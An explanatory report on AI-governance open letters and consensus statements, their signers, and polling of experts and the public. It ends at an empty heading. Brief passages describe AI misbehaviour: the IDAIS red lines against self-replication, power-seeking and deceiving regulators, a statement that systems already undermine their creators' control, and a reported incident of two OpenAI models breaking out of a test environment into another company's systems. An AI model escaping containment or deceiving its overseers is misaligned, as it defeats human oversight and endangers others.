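# Open letters and short consensus statements in AI governance

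## The main statements and how they are meant to influence policy

An open letter is a public text addressed to decision-makers, by name or by implication, and signed by people who endorse it. A consensus statement is shorter and worded so that people who disagree on much else can all sign it. Since March 2023, researchers, company executives and public figures have signed several such texts about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Some are meant to get governments or companies to slow AI development or ban part of it, while others are meant only to get people in power to take the danger seriously.

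Scientists used open letters and statements to influence policy long before AI was a political subject. In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed days before his death, urging governments to settle their disputes peacefully now that they had hydrogen bombs. It led to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both Cold War blocs discussed arms control. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (2024) draws a parallel with today's meetings of Chinese and Western AI scientists. A closer precedent is the January 2015 letter on research priorities from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signers, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, asked for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, but did not call for a halt to any work.

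Three organisers account for nine of the eleven main statements since then. The Future of Life Institute produced two, as did the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit in San Francisco. The other five came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of small meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

| Statement and date | Organiser | Addressee | Request | Signers |
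|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies, then governments | Halt training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Bengio, Russell, Musk; over 30,000 by July 2024 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Nobody named | Make AI extinction risk a global priority | Hinton, Bengio, Altman, Hassabis, Amodei; over 350 at release |
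| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | IDAIS | Governments, developers | Register and audit advanced models; shut down those that cross red lines | 19 |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | IDAIS | Governments, developers | Enforce five red lines | 24 |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | IDAIS | States | Prepare for emergencies, require safety cases, fund verification | 31 |
| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | IDAIS | Developers, states | Guard against AI that deceives or escapes control | 32 |
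| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society, CHAI | Governments | Agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 | Over 200 at release |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Nobody named | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Over 800 at release; over 100,000 by the end of 2025 |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | IDAIS | States, above all the US and China | Prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Bengio, Yao, Russell, Zhang and others |
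| Pacing letter, July 2026 | AI company employees | US government | Support tools for slowing automated AI development | AI company employees |
| MisAnthropic Statement, November 2026 | Center for AI Safety | The public, by implication | Reject Anthropic's claim to be a safe AI company | Over 1,000 by 24 November 2026 |

The signature counts in the last column are not directly comparable. Anyone could add a name to the pause letter (30,000 names) through a web form, whereas IDAIS signers had to attend the meeting in person (24 names in Beijing).

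### The public letters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) dates the pause letter to 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its strongest language model. Newspapers began covering the letter on 29 March. The signers called on "all AI labs to immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key developers, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not agree quickly. They also requested longer-term measures, including independent audits, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for safety research.

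Two days after that press coverage began, the organisers answered questions in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The pause would not affect products already on the market or most AI research. The letter's "more powerful than GPT-4" became "larger than GPT-4", and the institute suggested measuring this by the amount of computation in a training run, without proposing a threshold. It said it had asked the companies directly because it believed they would like a pause but felt competitive pressure to keep going, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Its precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on rules for resuming them.

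Staff of the Future of Life Institute wrote the letter in consultation with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. The text leaked before its planned release, and pranksters added the names of people who had never agreed to sign. By 31 March the institute counted more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and vouched for the names at the top of the list. Published totals range from about 30,000 to 50,000 signatures. The higher figure probably counts submitted names, and the lower one counts names that the institute had checked and displayed.

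The extinction statement of 30 May 2023 is one sentence of 22 words. Its signers hold that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, an AI researcher then at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because a longer letter gives people more to disagree with. The approach succeeded in that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed, but the sentence contains no request that anyone could carry out or refuse.

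The superintelligence statement, which the Future of Life Institute released on 22 October 2025, is also short, but it returns to making a demand. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support. The pause letter's six-month pause would end unless somebody extended it, whereas this prohibition would continue unless somebody showed that both conditions were met.

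A month earlier, on 22 September, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) had together released the Global Call for AI Red Lines as the United Nations General Assembly opened. A red line is a capability or use of AI that signers say nobody must ever develop or allow. According to CGTN's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025), the more than 200 signers included ten Nobel laureates and scientists from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The call sets a deadline of the end of 2026 and requires the lines to be clear and verifiable, but it leaves governments to decide which capabilities and uses to prohibit.

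The two 2026 statements from outside IDAIS are narrower. In the letter "Pacing the Frontier", employees of AI companies ask the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces their successors. They do not ask for a slowdown now.

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, of quietly weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves itself. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and that "we must reject its reckless attempt to amass power". The text names no law or regulator. The Next Web reported its release on 18 November 2026, just before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, and the Center for AI Safety reported over 1,000 signatures in issue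 86 of its newsletter. The signers include Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who is best known for arguing that AI should go faster. The text is a consensus statement by the definition above, but the consensus is about a company and hardly extends to AI policy.

### The IDAIS texts

The IDAIS statements are longer, and the people who sign them also write them. Bengio, Russell, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu, started the series in 2023. The organiser, the Safe AI Forum, began inside the nonprofit FAR.AI and became independent in late 2024, according to FAR.AI's *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*. Participants meet for several days, agree on a text, and usually present it to officials before they go home. This resembles track II diplomacy, in which people without an official position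 hold talks that their governments would find hard to hold. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) drew on research about such talks to advise organisers. Heide went on to run the Safe AI Forum, so the paper was written by people who favour the method.

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park near Oxford on 18–20 October 2023, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The statement came out on 31 October, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The full version, in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), recommends that governments require developers to register models above a capability threshold, including open-source copies. Governments should also monitor large data centres, track incidents and require independent audits. If a system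 crosses a red line, its operators should have to shut it down immediately, along with every copy. Developers should spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

What the red lines were had to wait for Beijing. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five, and the signers describe the list as incomplete:

- No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people have expressly agreed to it and help to carry it out. Building a new system of similar or greater ability counts.
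- No AI system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- No AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
- No AI system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm.
- No AI system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it is likely or able to cross any of the other lines.

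The lines on replication, cyberattack and deception prohibit capabilities, so a laboratory test could in principle show a breach before any harm. A regulator would need to see a system act to find a breach of the line on power-seeking, which prohibits actions. The ban on deception protects the other four, since tests are unreliable if the system can mislead the testers. Words such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious" would all need numbers or tests behind them. The signers acknowledge this and want methods for measuring the lines in place before there is a meaningful risk of crossing them. Developers would carry the burden of proof. States would enforce the lines partly by limiting global market access to countries whose domestic rules pass an international audit.

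The Beijing meeting also had the most participants from Chinese industry. The signatories listed in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* include the chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance. On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) says the officials "expressed enthusiasm", though this is the hosts' own description of a private meeting.

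IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from the Venice meeting six months later, focuses on enforcement and makes three proposals. One is emergency preparedness, with an international body that would bring national AI safety authorities together and ensure that states adopt a minimum set of measures, including model registration, incident reporting and "tripwires" that trigger a response. Another is a safety assurance framework. Models below an early-warning threshold would need only limited testing. For models above it, developers would have to submit, before deployment, a safety case, which the signers define as a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community that the design is safe. Independent auditors would check the safety case, and monitoring would continue after release.

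The remaining Venice proposal is for research on verification, techniques that let a state check what a developer or another state claims about its AI. The signers mention audits, software logs and mechanisms built into AI chips. This proposal may matter most for a treaty between rivals, because neither side has much reason to hold back if it cannot see whether the other does. The Venice text also asks states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. Both earlier statements demanded a third of research budgets, which the Venice text softens to "a significant fraction" of global spending.

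In Shanghai in July 2025, the signers wrote that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts", whereas earlier statements had placed the danger in the future. The new statement focused on misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend, and especially on deception. It asked for safety assurance from developers, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that are global, verifiable and, according to the summary in Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), "behavioral". The focus on behaviour is a real change, because the Beijing list of red lines had leaned towards capabilities, and more capable models cross such lines almost by definition. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation whose chief executive signed the statement, otherwise found much of it familiar from the earlier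 meetings.

The London meeting of 17–19 April 2026 shifted the focus from AI that escapes control to people who misuse it. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) lists the four founders of the series among the signers. The signers' most striking forecast is that within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity will gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. They add that "some damage is now likely" and expect biological misuse to follow on a slower timeline.

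The full statement, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), calls on governments and developers to jointly set thresholds of cyber capability that trigger testing and, where necessary, a delayed release. The signers want these thresholds written into a legal compact because they consider voluntary commitments insufficient. They also want defenders to get early access to new models so that they can repair weaknesses before attackers find them. To reduce biological risks, they call for mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. They also want developers of open-weight models, which cannot be recalled once people have downloaded them, to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data, which they describe as a way to gain time.

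The Chinese and English versions do not always match. The Oxford statement says in English that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades", but in Chinese that it will. The stakes in the London statement are trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. These differences don't affect what the statements request, but they make the signatories' agreement a little looser than the single list of names suggests.

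### From signatures to policy

None of these texts is binding, so they can change policy only by changing what other people notice, believe or dare to propose.

Agenda-setting is influence over which problems the public and governments pay attention to, rather than over what they decide. The term comes from Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign. Their 1972 article compared the issues these voters considered most important with the issues that got the most space in the news they received. The two rankings correlated almost perfectly (about 0.97). A correlation in one town cannot show which way the influence ran, since editors also follow their readers. Shanto Iyengar, Mark Peters and Donald Kinder tested this in 1982 by editing television newscasts. Viewers who saw more stories about a problem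 came to rate it as more important.

*Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the political scientist John Kingdon, draws on 247 interviews with people in and around US health and transport policy. Kingdon distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the much shorter list they are about to decide on. He argued that a subject gets onto the shorter list when a recognised problem, a worked-out proposal and a favourable political moment coincide, and that such openings close quickly. The extinction statement could only help officials recognise the problem, while the Venice text supplies proposals. The signers have little control over the political moment.

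An open letter can affect attention, opinion or decisions without affecting all three. Attention shows in news coverage and in how often officials raise the subject. Opinion is what people believe about the danger and which policies they favour. A decision is a law, a treaty, a budget or a change in company policy. A letter might double the coverage of AI risk without changing opinion, and a government might act on a text that hardly any voters have heard of.

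The simplest way a statement can work is by informing outsiders that people who build or study AI are worried about it. If it does, readers should raise their estimate of how many experts are worried, and perhaps become more worried themselves. Researchers can test this by showing the text to a random half of a sample. The effect should be strongest in people who had assumed that experts were not worried, and it should shrink with each new letter as more people already know that experts are worried.

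A statement can also affect people who already agree with it. The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can back without being dismissed as extreme. Joseph Overton, of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s to explain the purpose of think tanks. He thought that politicians rarely move the window themselves, so outsiders have to. The Center for AI Safety gave a similar reason for the extinction statement in 2023, writing that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that it wanted to remove this obstacle. People who privately share a worry may keep quiet because they fear they are alone, and a public list of respected names shows them that they are not. If this works, scientists and politicians who had avoided the subject take it up, and proposals that used to attract ridicule are considered,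 even if anonymous polls don't change. This effect is harder to test than the effect on readers, because nobody can observe the window itself.

Statements can also give officials who are already willing to act something to cite. The IDAIS meetings suit this purpose because the scientists hand over a finished text in person. After the Venice meeting, Ya-Qin Zhang claimed that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in making policy (FAR.AI, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, 2024). Zhang co-founded the series, so the claim needs support from the governments' own documents, such as a statement's name or wording in speeches, hearings or draft laws. An unusual provision is better evidence than a common phrase. If a bill required developers to spend a third of their research budget on safety, the Oxford and Beijing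 texts would be plausible sources, whereas an official who talks about "red lines" could have picked up the term elsewhere.

Timing makes the statements' influence harder to judge, because organisers release them when people are already paying attention. The pause letter came out just after GPT-4, the Oxford text just before a summit, the red lines call during the General Assembly and the MisAnthropic Statement on the eve of a share sale. Coverage and official interest would probably have risen in those weeks anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison attributes some of the event's effect to the letter.

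## What the signatures show about expert opinion

A signature shows that one person was willing to support a text in public. It doesn't show how much of the text that person agreed with, or what the experts who didn't sign think. Interviews with signers can help answer the first question, and surveys of experts can help answer the second.

### Why people signed the pause letter

Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signers of the pause letter why they signed. They wrote the study as MIT students, for a course, a few weeks after the letter came out. They emailed 143 people: the first 100 signers with public addresses, plus nearly every early signer connected to MIT. They got 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. People without time for an interview could fill in an online form. The interviewees came from five continents and included retired academics, active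 researchers, law professors and chief executives. Each approved how the paper presented their views.

Almost none of the signers had signed in the hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signer expected one. Some rejected most of the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. An anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter. A large majority did not foresee the apocalyptic scenario that parts of the letter warn about.

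These signatories all believed that companies were developing AI too fast and that somebody should say so publicly, but they differed on who needed to hear it. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter made it somewhat easier for companies to justify being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted to reach regulators and expected nothing from the signatures themselves. The researcher Joe Kwon would have been happy with more public attention even if the moratorium failed.

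Their worries were just as mixed. Many talked about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs or the power of a few companies, and only a few put extinction first. None of them wanted to leave AI entirely to the free market, but they disagreed about how far to restrict it. Perilli wanted OpenAI only to let outsiders scrutinise its data and training, not to stop what it was doing. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 because he thought even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity was too high.

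Counting these signatures as votes for a six-month halt would therefore misread many of them. The interviews show that reluctant signers existed, including some prominent ones, but can't establish what share of the letter's 30,000 signers they made up. About three quarters of the people Struckman and Kupiec emailed did not contribute, and those who had doubts to explain may have been keener to talk. MIT is overrepresented in the sample, which consists of early signers. The Future of Life Institute had approached many of them personally, whereas most later signers found the web form themselves and may have cared more about an actual pause. Struckman and Kupiec admit to "unabashed sampling bias" and point out that they did not sample experts who disagreed with the letter.

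### The missing denominator

Unlike a survey, a signature list doesn't show what share of experts holds a view, because it includes only people who agree. Organisers rarely publish how many people they approached, how many refused and how many never answered, so a list of 1,000 experts could be the result of 1,250 invitations or 50,000. Organisers also tend to approach people they expect to agree. A longer list doesn't solve this selection problem, because the organisers may only have asked more people.

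The pacing letter is a partial exception, because only employees of AI companies could sign it and the sizes of those companies are roughly known. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces a calculation by Andrew Trask that divides the number of signers by the number of employees on LinkedIn on 28 July 2026.

| Company | Share who signed | Employees on LinkedIn | Signers |
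|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,219 | 199 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,473 | 350 |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,567 | 546 |
| All three | 4% | 26,259 | 1,095 |

At least 4% of employees supported the letter, but the true share may be higher. The signature count does not distinguish an engineer who read the letter and refused from a lawyer who never heard of it. Senior staff signed at a much higher rate. The chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta and Thinking Machines all signed, as did Anthropic's chief executive and several of its co-founders. A government may reasonably give those signatures more weight than the percentage, but they are evidence only of what the companies' leaders think. The views of the 96% of employees who did not sign remain unknown.

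### What surveys of researchers add

In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, about 15% of those it contacted. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and respondents disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. The survey was the best evidence available at the time that the worry in the extinction statement extended well beyond its signers, but it gave much less support to the pause letter.

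In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich objected that many of the survey's questions were written from the perspective of people who already worry about extinction. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine able to outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher believes. The gap between 38% and 51% shows that wording affected the answers.

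The survey's low response rate is also a problem, because worried researchers may have been more willing to answer. But the number of researchers contacted is known, so readers can calculate how much this could matter, which they can't do for the extinction statement. If every researcher who didn't respond would have put the risk below 10%, the lowest figure for the share who put it at 10% or higher would fall from 38% of respondents to about 6% of everyone contacted.

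A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the respondents came from over 90 countries, and existential threat was not their main worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) presents the survey as a check on a public debate in which a few powerful voices stress extreme promises and threats.

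This is compatible with the 2023 result. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation first, because it is already happening. The same person could consistently sign the extinction statement, which calls the risk "a global priority" but doesn't rank it above everything else. The London survey suggests that extinction doesn't dominate researchers' thinking, but it is weaker evidence that they don't take the risk seriously.

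Survey questions about the speed of AI development are closer to the letters' proposals. Tech Brew (2025) reported on a survey in which four in ten AI researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. Sandle (2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

The two questions are too different to show a rise from 40% to over 50%. A researcher who opposes maximum speed may be content with the current speed, and "slowing or stopping" combines people who would accept a modest delay with people who want a ban. The newer figure suggests that wanting a slower pace is now common among AI researchers, which a list of signers could not have shown. It is weaker evidence of support for any particular measure, such as the superintelligence statement's prohibition.

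### Breadth against content

Every clause in a statement gives somebody a reason not to sign. Suppose 80% of experts accept each of three clauses, and their views on each clause are independent. The share who accept all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. In practice, people who accept one clause tend to accept the others, so the true share is probably higher. It could reach 80% if the same people reject all three clauses, or fall to 40% if different people reject each one. David Krueger's one-sentence format for the extinction statement avoided this loss by making a single claim and no request.

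The pause-letter interviews complicate the model, however, because people also sign letters they don't fully accept. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand, told Struckman and Kupiec that signers weigh up the text and sign if they agree with its overall sentiment. If many people do this, a long letter can keep its signers, but readers can't tell which clauses they support. An extra clause therefore either reduces the number of signatures or makes them less informative.

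The superintelligence statement's two conditions for lifting the ban, broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support, could in principle be met, so they attract people who would never sign a permanent ban. But each condition can also deter people. A researcher might trust a scientific consensus but see no reason for the public to have a veto, while someone else might think that scientists will never agree, which would make the ban permanent in practice. Signers could also disagree about how close the conditions are to being met. The signatures are therefore good evidence that signers oppose building superintelligence now, but poor evidence of what would change their minds.

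The organisers of the pacing letter chose the verb "pace" over "pause". thezvi considers this one of the letter's key moves, along with requesting preparation for a slowdown instead of a slowdown, and not spelling out the worst dangers. The signers' comments show that people with very different views on slowing down could accept the same wording. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that companies and countries must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy was "not in favor of stopping". Micah Carroll, also at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an international slowdown or even an indefinite ban, whereas Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

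Peter Wildeford, an AI policy specialist who had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that they don't want a pause. Headlines about AI workers calling for a slowdown therefore overstate what they signed. The signatures support the narrower but still notable conclusion that over 1,200 people at competing companies want a slowdown to be possible.

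### Is a vague statement worth signing?

Critics have complained since 2023 that these letters and statements are vague. The extinction statement describes no scenario in which AI kills everyone and names no action to prevent it. The superintelligence statement doesn't define "broad scientific consensus" or specify who would measure it. Nolan found the pacing letter "slightly vague" and suggested that this may have been a response to an unsettled policy climate in Washington.

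Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed the pacing letter clause by clause, in comments that thezvi reproduces. He thinks the phrase "emerging risks" is ambiguous. He expects readers to think of recent failures, such as the incident OpenAI had just disclosed, in which two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. He suspects many signers mean future systems that hide their tracks, improve themselves and displace humanity. Soares also objects to the terms "security measures" and "oversight" because they make the problem sound manageable by ordinary means. He still considered the statement decent "by the standards of 2024".

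In reply, thezvi agrees that the ambiguity is deliberate and defends it because a more explicit letter would have had fewer signers, and fewer important ones. The number and importance of signers might matter for a reason that John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave on the website of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. For something to be common knowledge, everybody must know it and also know that the others know it. An OpenAI scientist and an Anthropic scientist may each privately think that a slowdown could become necessary, but neither can count on the other's cooperation until both have said so where the other can see it.

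This is a good defence of a minimal text, but it applies only to what the text says. The pacing letter makes it common knowledge that many staff at rival companies want tools for slowing down. It doesn't make it common knowledge that signers believe AI might kill everyone, even if most of them do, because the letter doesn't say so. Soares is right that this belief is missing, and thezvi is probably right that including it would have meant fewer signatures. They disagree about whether politicians will act on the milder version.

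Being vague about the danger also does less harm than being vague about the request. Outsiders can check whether the US government has supported an international effort to develop pacing tools, but to check whether a government has made extinction risk a priority, they would first have to decide what that involves.

### Hype and self-interest

Another common charge is that executives sign for financial gain. A warning that a product could end the world may also convince investors and customers that it is extraordinarily powerful, and strict rules may burden small rivals more than large companies with big legal departments.

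Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* reported early versions of the charge when the extinction statement came out. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" that distracts from present harms. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff said the executives were bluffing, like people shouting "hold me back!", but he also told the magazine that most of the signers meant well.

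Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement but had not signed the pause letter, which called for a six-month halt to their companies' most important work. The extinction statement committed them to nothing, so their signatures are weak evidence of conviction. Self-interest could also be a reason to sign the pause letter. Elon Musk, who signed it, registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month, and a halt at the level of GPT-4 would have given it time to catch up.

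The charge that the warnings were marketing poorly explains the lists as a whole. Most of the academics who signed had no product to sell, and Geoffrey Hinton had left Google weeks before the extinction statement to speak freely about the risks. The researchers who assigned a substantial probability to extinction in the 2023 survey got no publicity for it. By 2026, a reputation for building dangerous systems had also become a commercial disadvantage. Nolan reports that two Anthropic models were suspended for several weeks that summer to comply with US export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities.

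The suspicion about rules is harder to dismiss. Companies that sincerely want to slow down but can't do so alone will ask for rules that bind everyone, and so will companies that want to hold back their competitors. Their motives therefore have to be judged by the details of the rules. A limit on the largest training runs would mostly restrict the leaders, whereas a costly licence for every developer would protect them. The pacing letter leaves all such details open, so its signers have not yet shown which kind of rule they would accept.

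The same suspicion exists internationally. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the American companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic". A slowdown that began while American companies were ahead could help them stay ahead, even if every signer wanted it for safety reasons.

### False names and missing names

Signature lists can include people who never agreed to sign. The pause letter of March 2023 had false names on it, including that of Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, who announced that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise.

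*Pacing the Frontier* lists signers' job titles and employers next to their names, so a supposed signer's colleagues could spot a false entry. One OpenAI employee appears only as "roon", his online pseudonym. He said that he had signed with his real name and that the organisers preferred the pseudonym, so they apparently knew who he was even if some readers don't. Checks like these can establish who signed, but they would not have caught the pause-letter signer who hadn't read the whole letter.

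Lists can also leave out people who agree. When the extinction statement was released, Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called it a "coming out" and said that many people in the field had expressed such concerns only in private. The 2023 survey later gave this claim some support. Hendrycks has also said that some groups privately backed the MisAnthropic Statement but were afraid to sign it.

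The claim is plausible, because a group that hopes for Anthropic's money, cooperation or goodwill has a reason to keep quiet. But Hendrycks organised the statement and benefits if people think its support is wider than the list. Without names or a count, readers can't tell how much support exists beyond the 1,000 signatures. Fear would also affect some texts much more than others. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the pacing letter, so their employees risked little by signing it. Employees of xAI, which thezvi found conspicuously absent, had no such assurance. The list doesn't show whether they disagreed with the letter, worried about their jobs or never received an invitation.

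## What polls and experiments show about public opinion

Polls can measure support for a statement's request among people its organisers did not approach. In April 2023, about two weeks after newspapers began covering the pause letter, the think tank Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 US adults about it. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% would oppose one, with most of the rest neutral. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every demographic group examined, and support varied little by political party.

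This support was fairly shallow. In the same poll, 72% of respondents worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives. Only 4% picked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42% picked nuclear war. Elsey and Moss warned that questions on such a new topic may elicit "pseudo-opinions", which people form only because they were asked.

The extinction statement got slightly more support than the pause. In a second poll, of 2,407 adults, 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed, according to Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023). The think tank then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Among those who disagreed, 36% said other problems mattered more, and many of them mentioned climate change. Another 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and about 22% said it was not a threat yet. The most common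 objection is partly to the wording, which puts AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and someone could reject that comparison and still want governments to reduce the risk.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the superintelligence statement, published its own poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three days before the statement. Of 2,000 US adults, a combined 64% thought either that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

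The newest independent poll, by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, asked 2,140 adults a broader question in late September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The institute's figure was also 64%, but this is a coincidence, because a person can find the pace too fast without wanting to prohibit anything. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, on a poll from the same month, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. They may still want to stop development of the most powerful systems. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a poll in which over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent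 AI.

### Why agreement is not influence

People can agree with a statement they have never heard of, and the superintelligence poll is the clearest case. Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the poll, reports in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) that interviews ended on 5 October 2025, 17 days before the statement's release, so the statement did not persuade the 64% who agreed with it.

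Polling trends don't show whether the statements changed public opinion either. The two best-known statements came out in 2023, yet Gallup (2026) found that American attitudes to AI improved for two years before cooling in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier. The superintelligence statement came out during that year, but fear for jobs and education also grew over the same period.

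Wording alone can change the figures by as much. The think tank's 2023 poll found 59% agreement with the extinction statement, but 70% of voters agreed with the same sentence in a YouGov poll that July, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The two polls sampled different populations, and the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for AI regulation, sponsored the second. In AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), support for banning local data centres falls from 57% to 38% when respondents can choose safety standards instead.

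Sponsors also decide what respondents learn before they answer. The Future of Life Institute's poll began with short descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. Many people don't know these terms, so some explanation is unavoidable, but descriptions can influence answers. Monmouth University described AI as computers that can think for themselves, and only 9% of its respondents expected more good than harm. In a poll by Elsey and Moss a few months later, 48% did. They suspected that Monmouth's description caused the difference, although their own question also offered more intermediate answers.

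Despite these limitations, the polls are useful because several pollsters, with different sponsors and questions, have found more Americans in favor of caution than against it. Politicians who back a slowdown would therefore not be defying public opinion, but the polls can't show that any letter caused this public support.

### Studies that measure change

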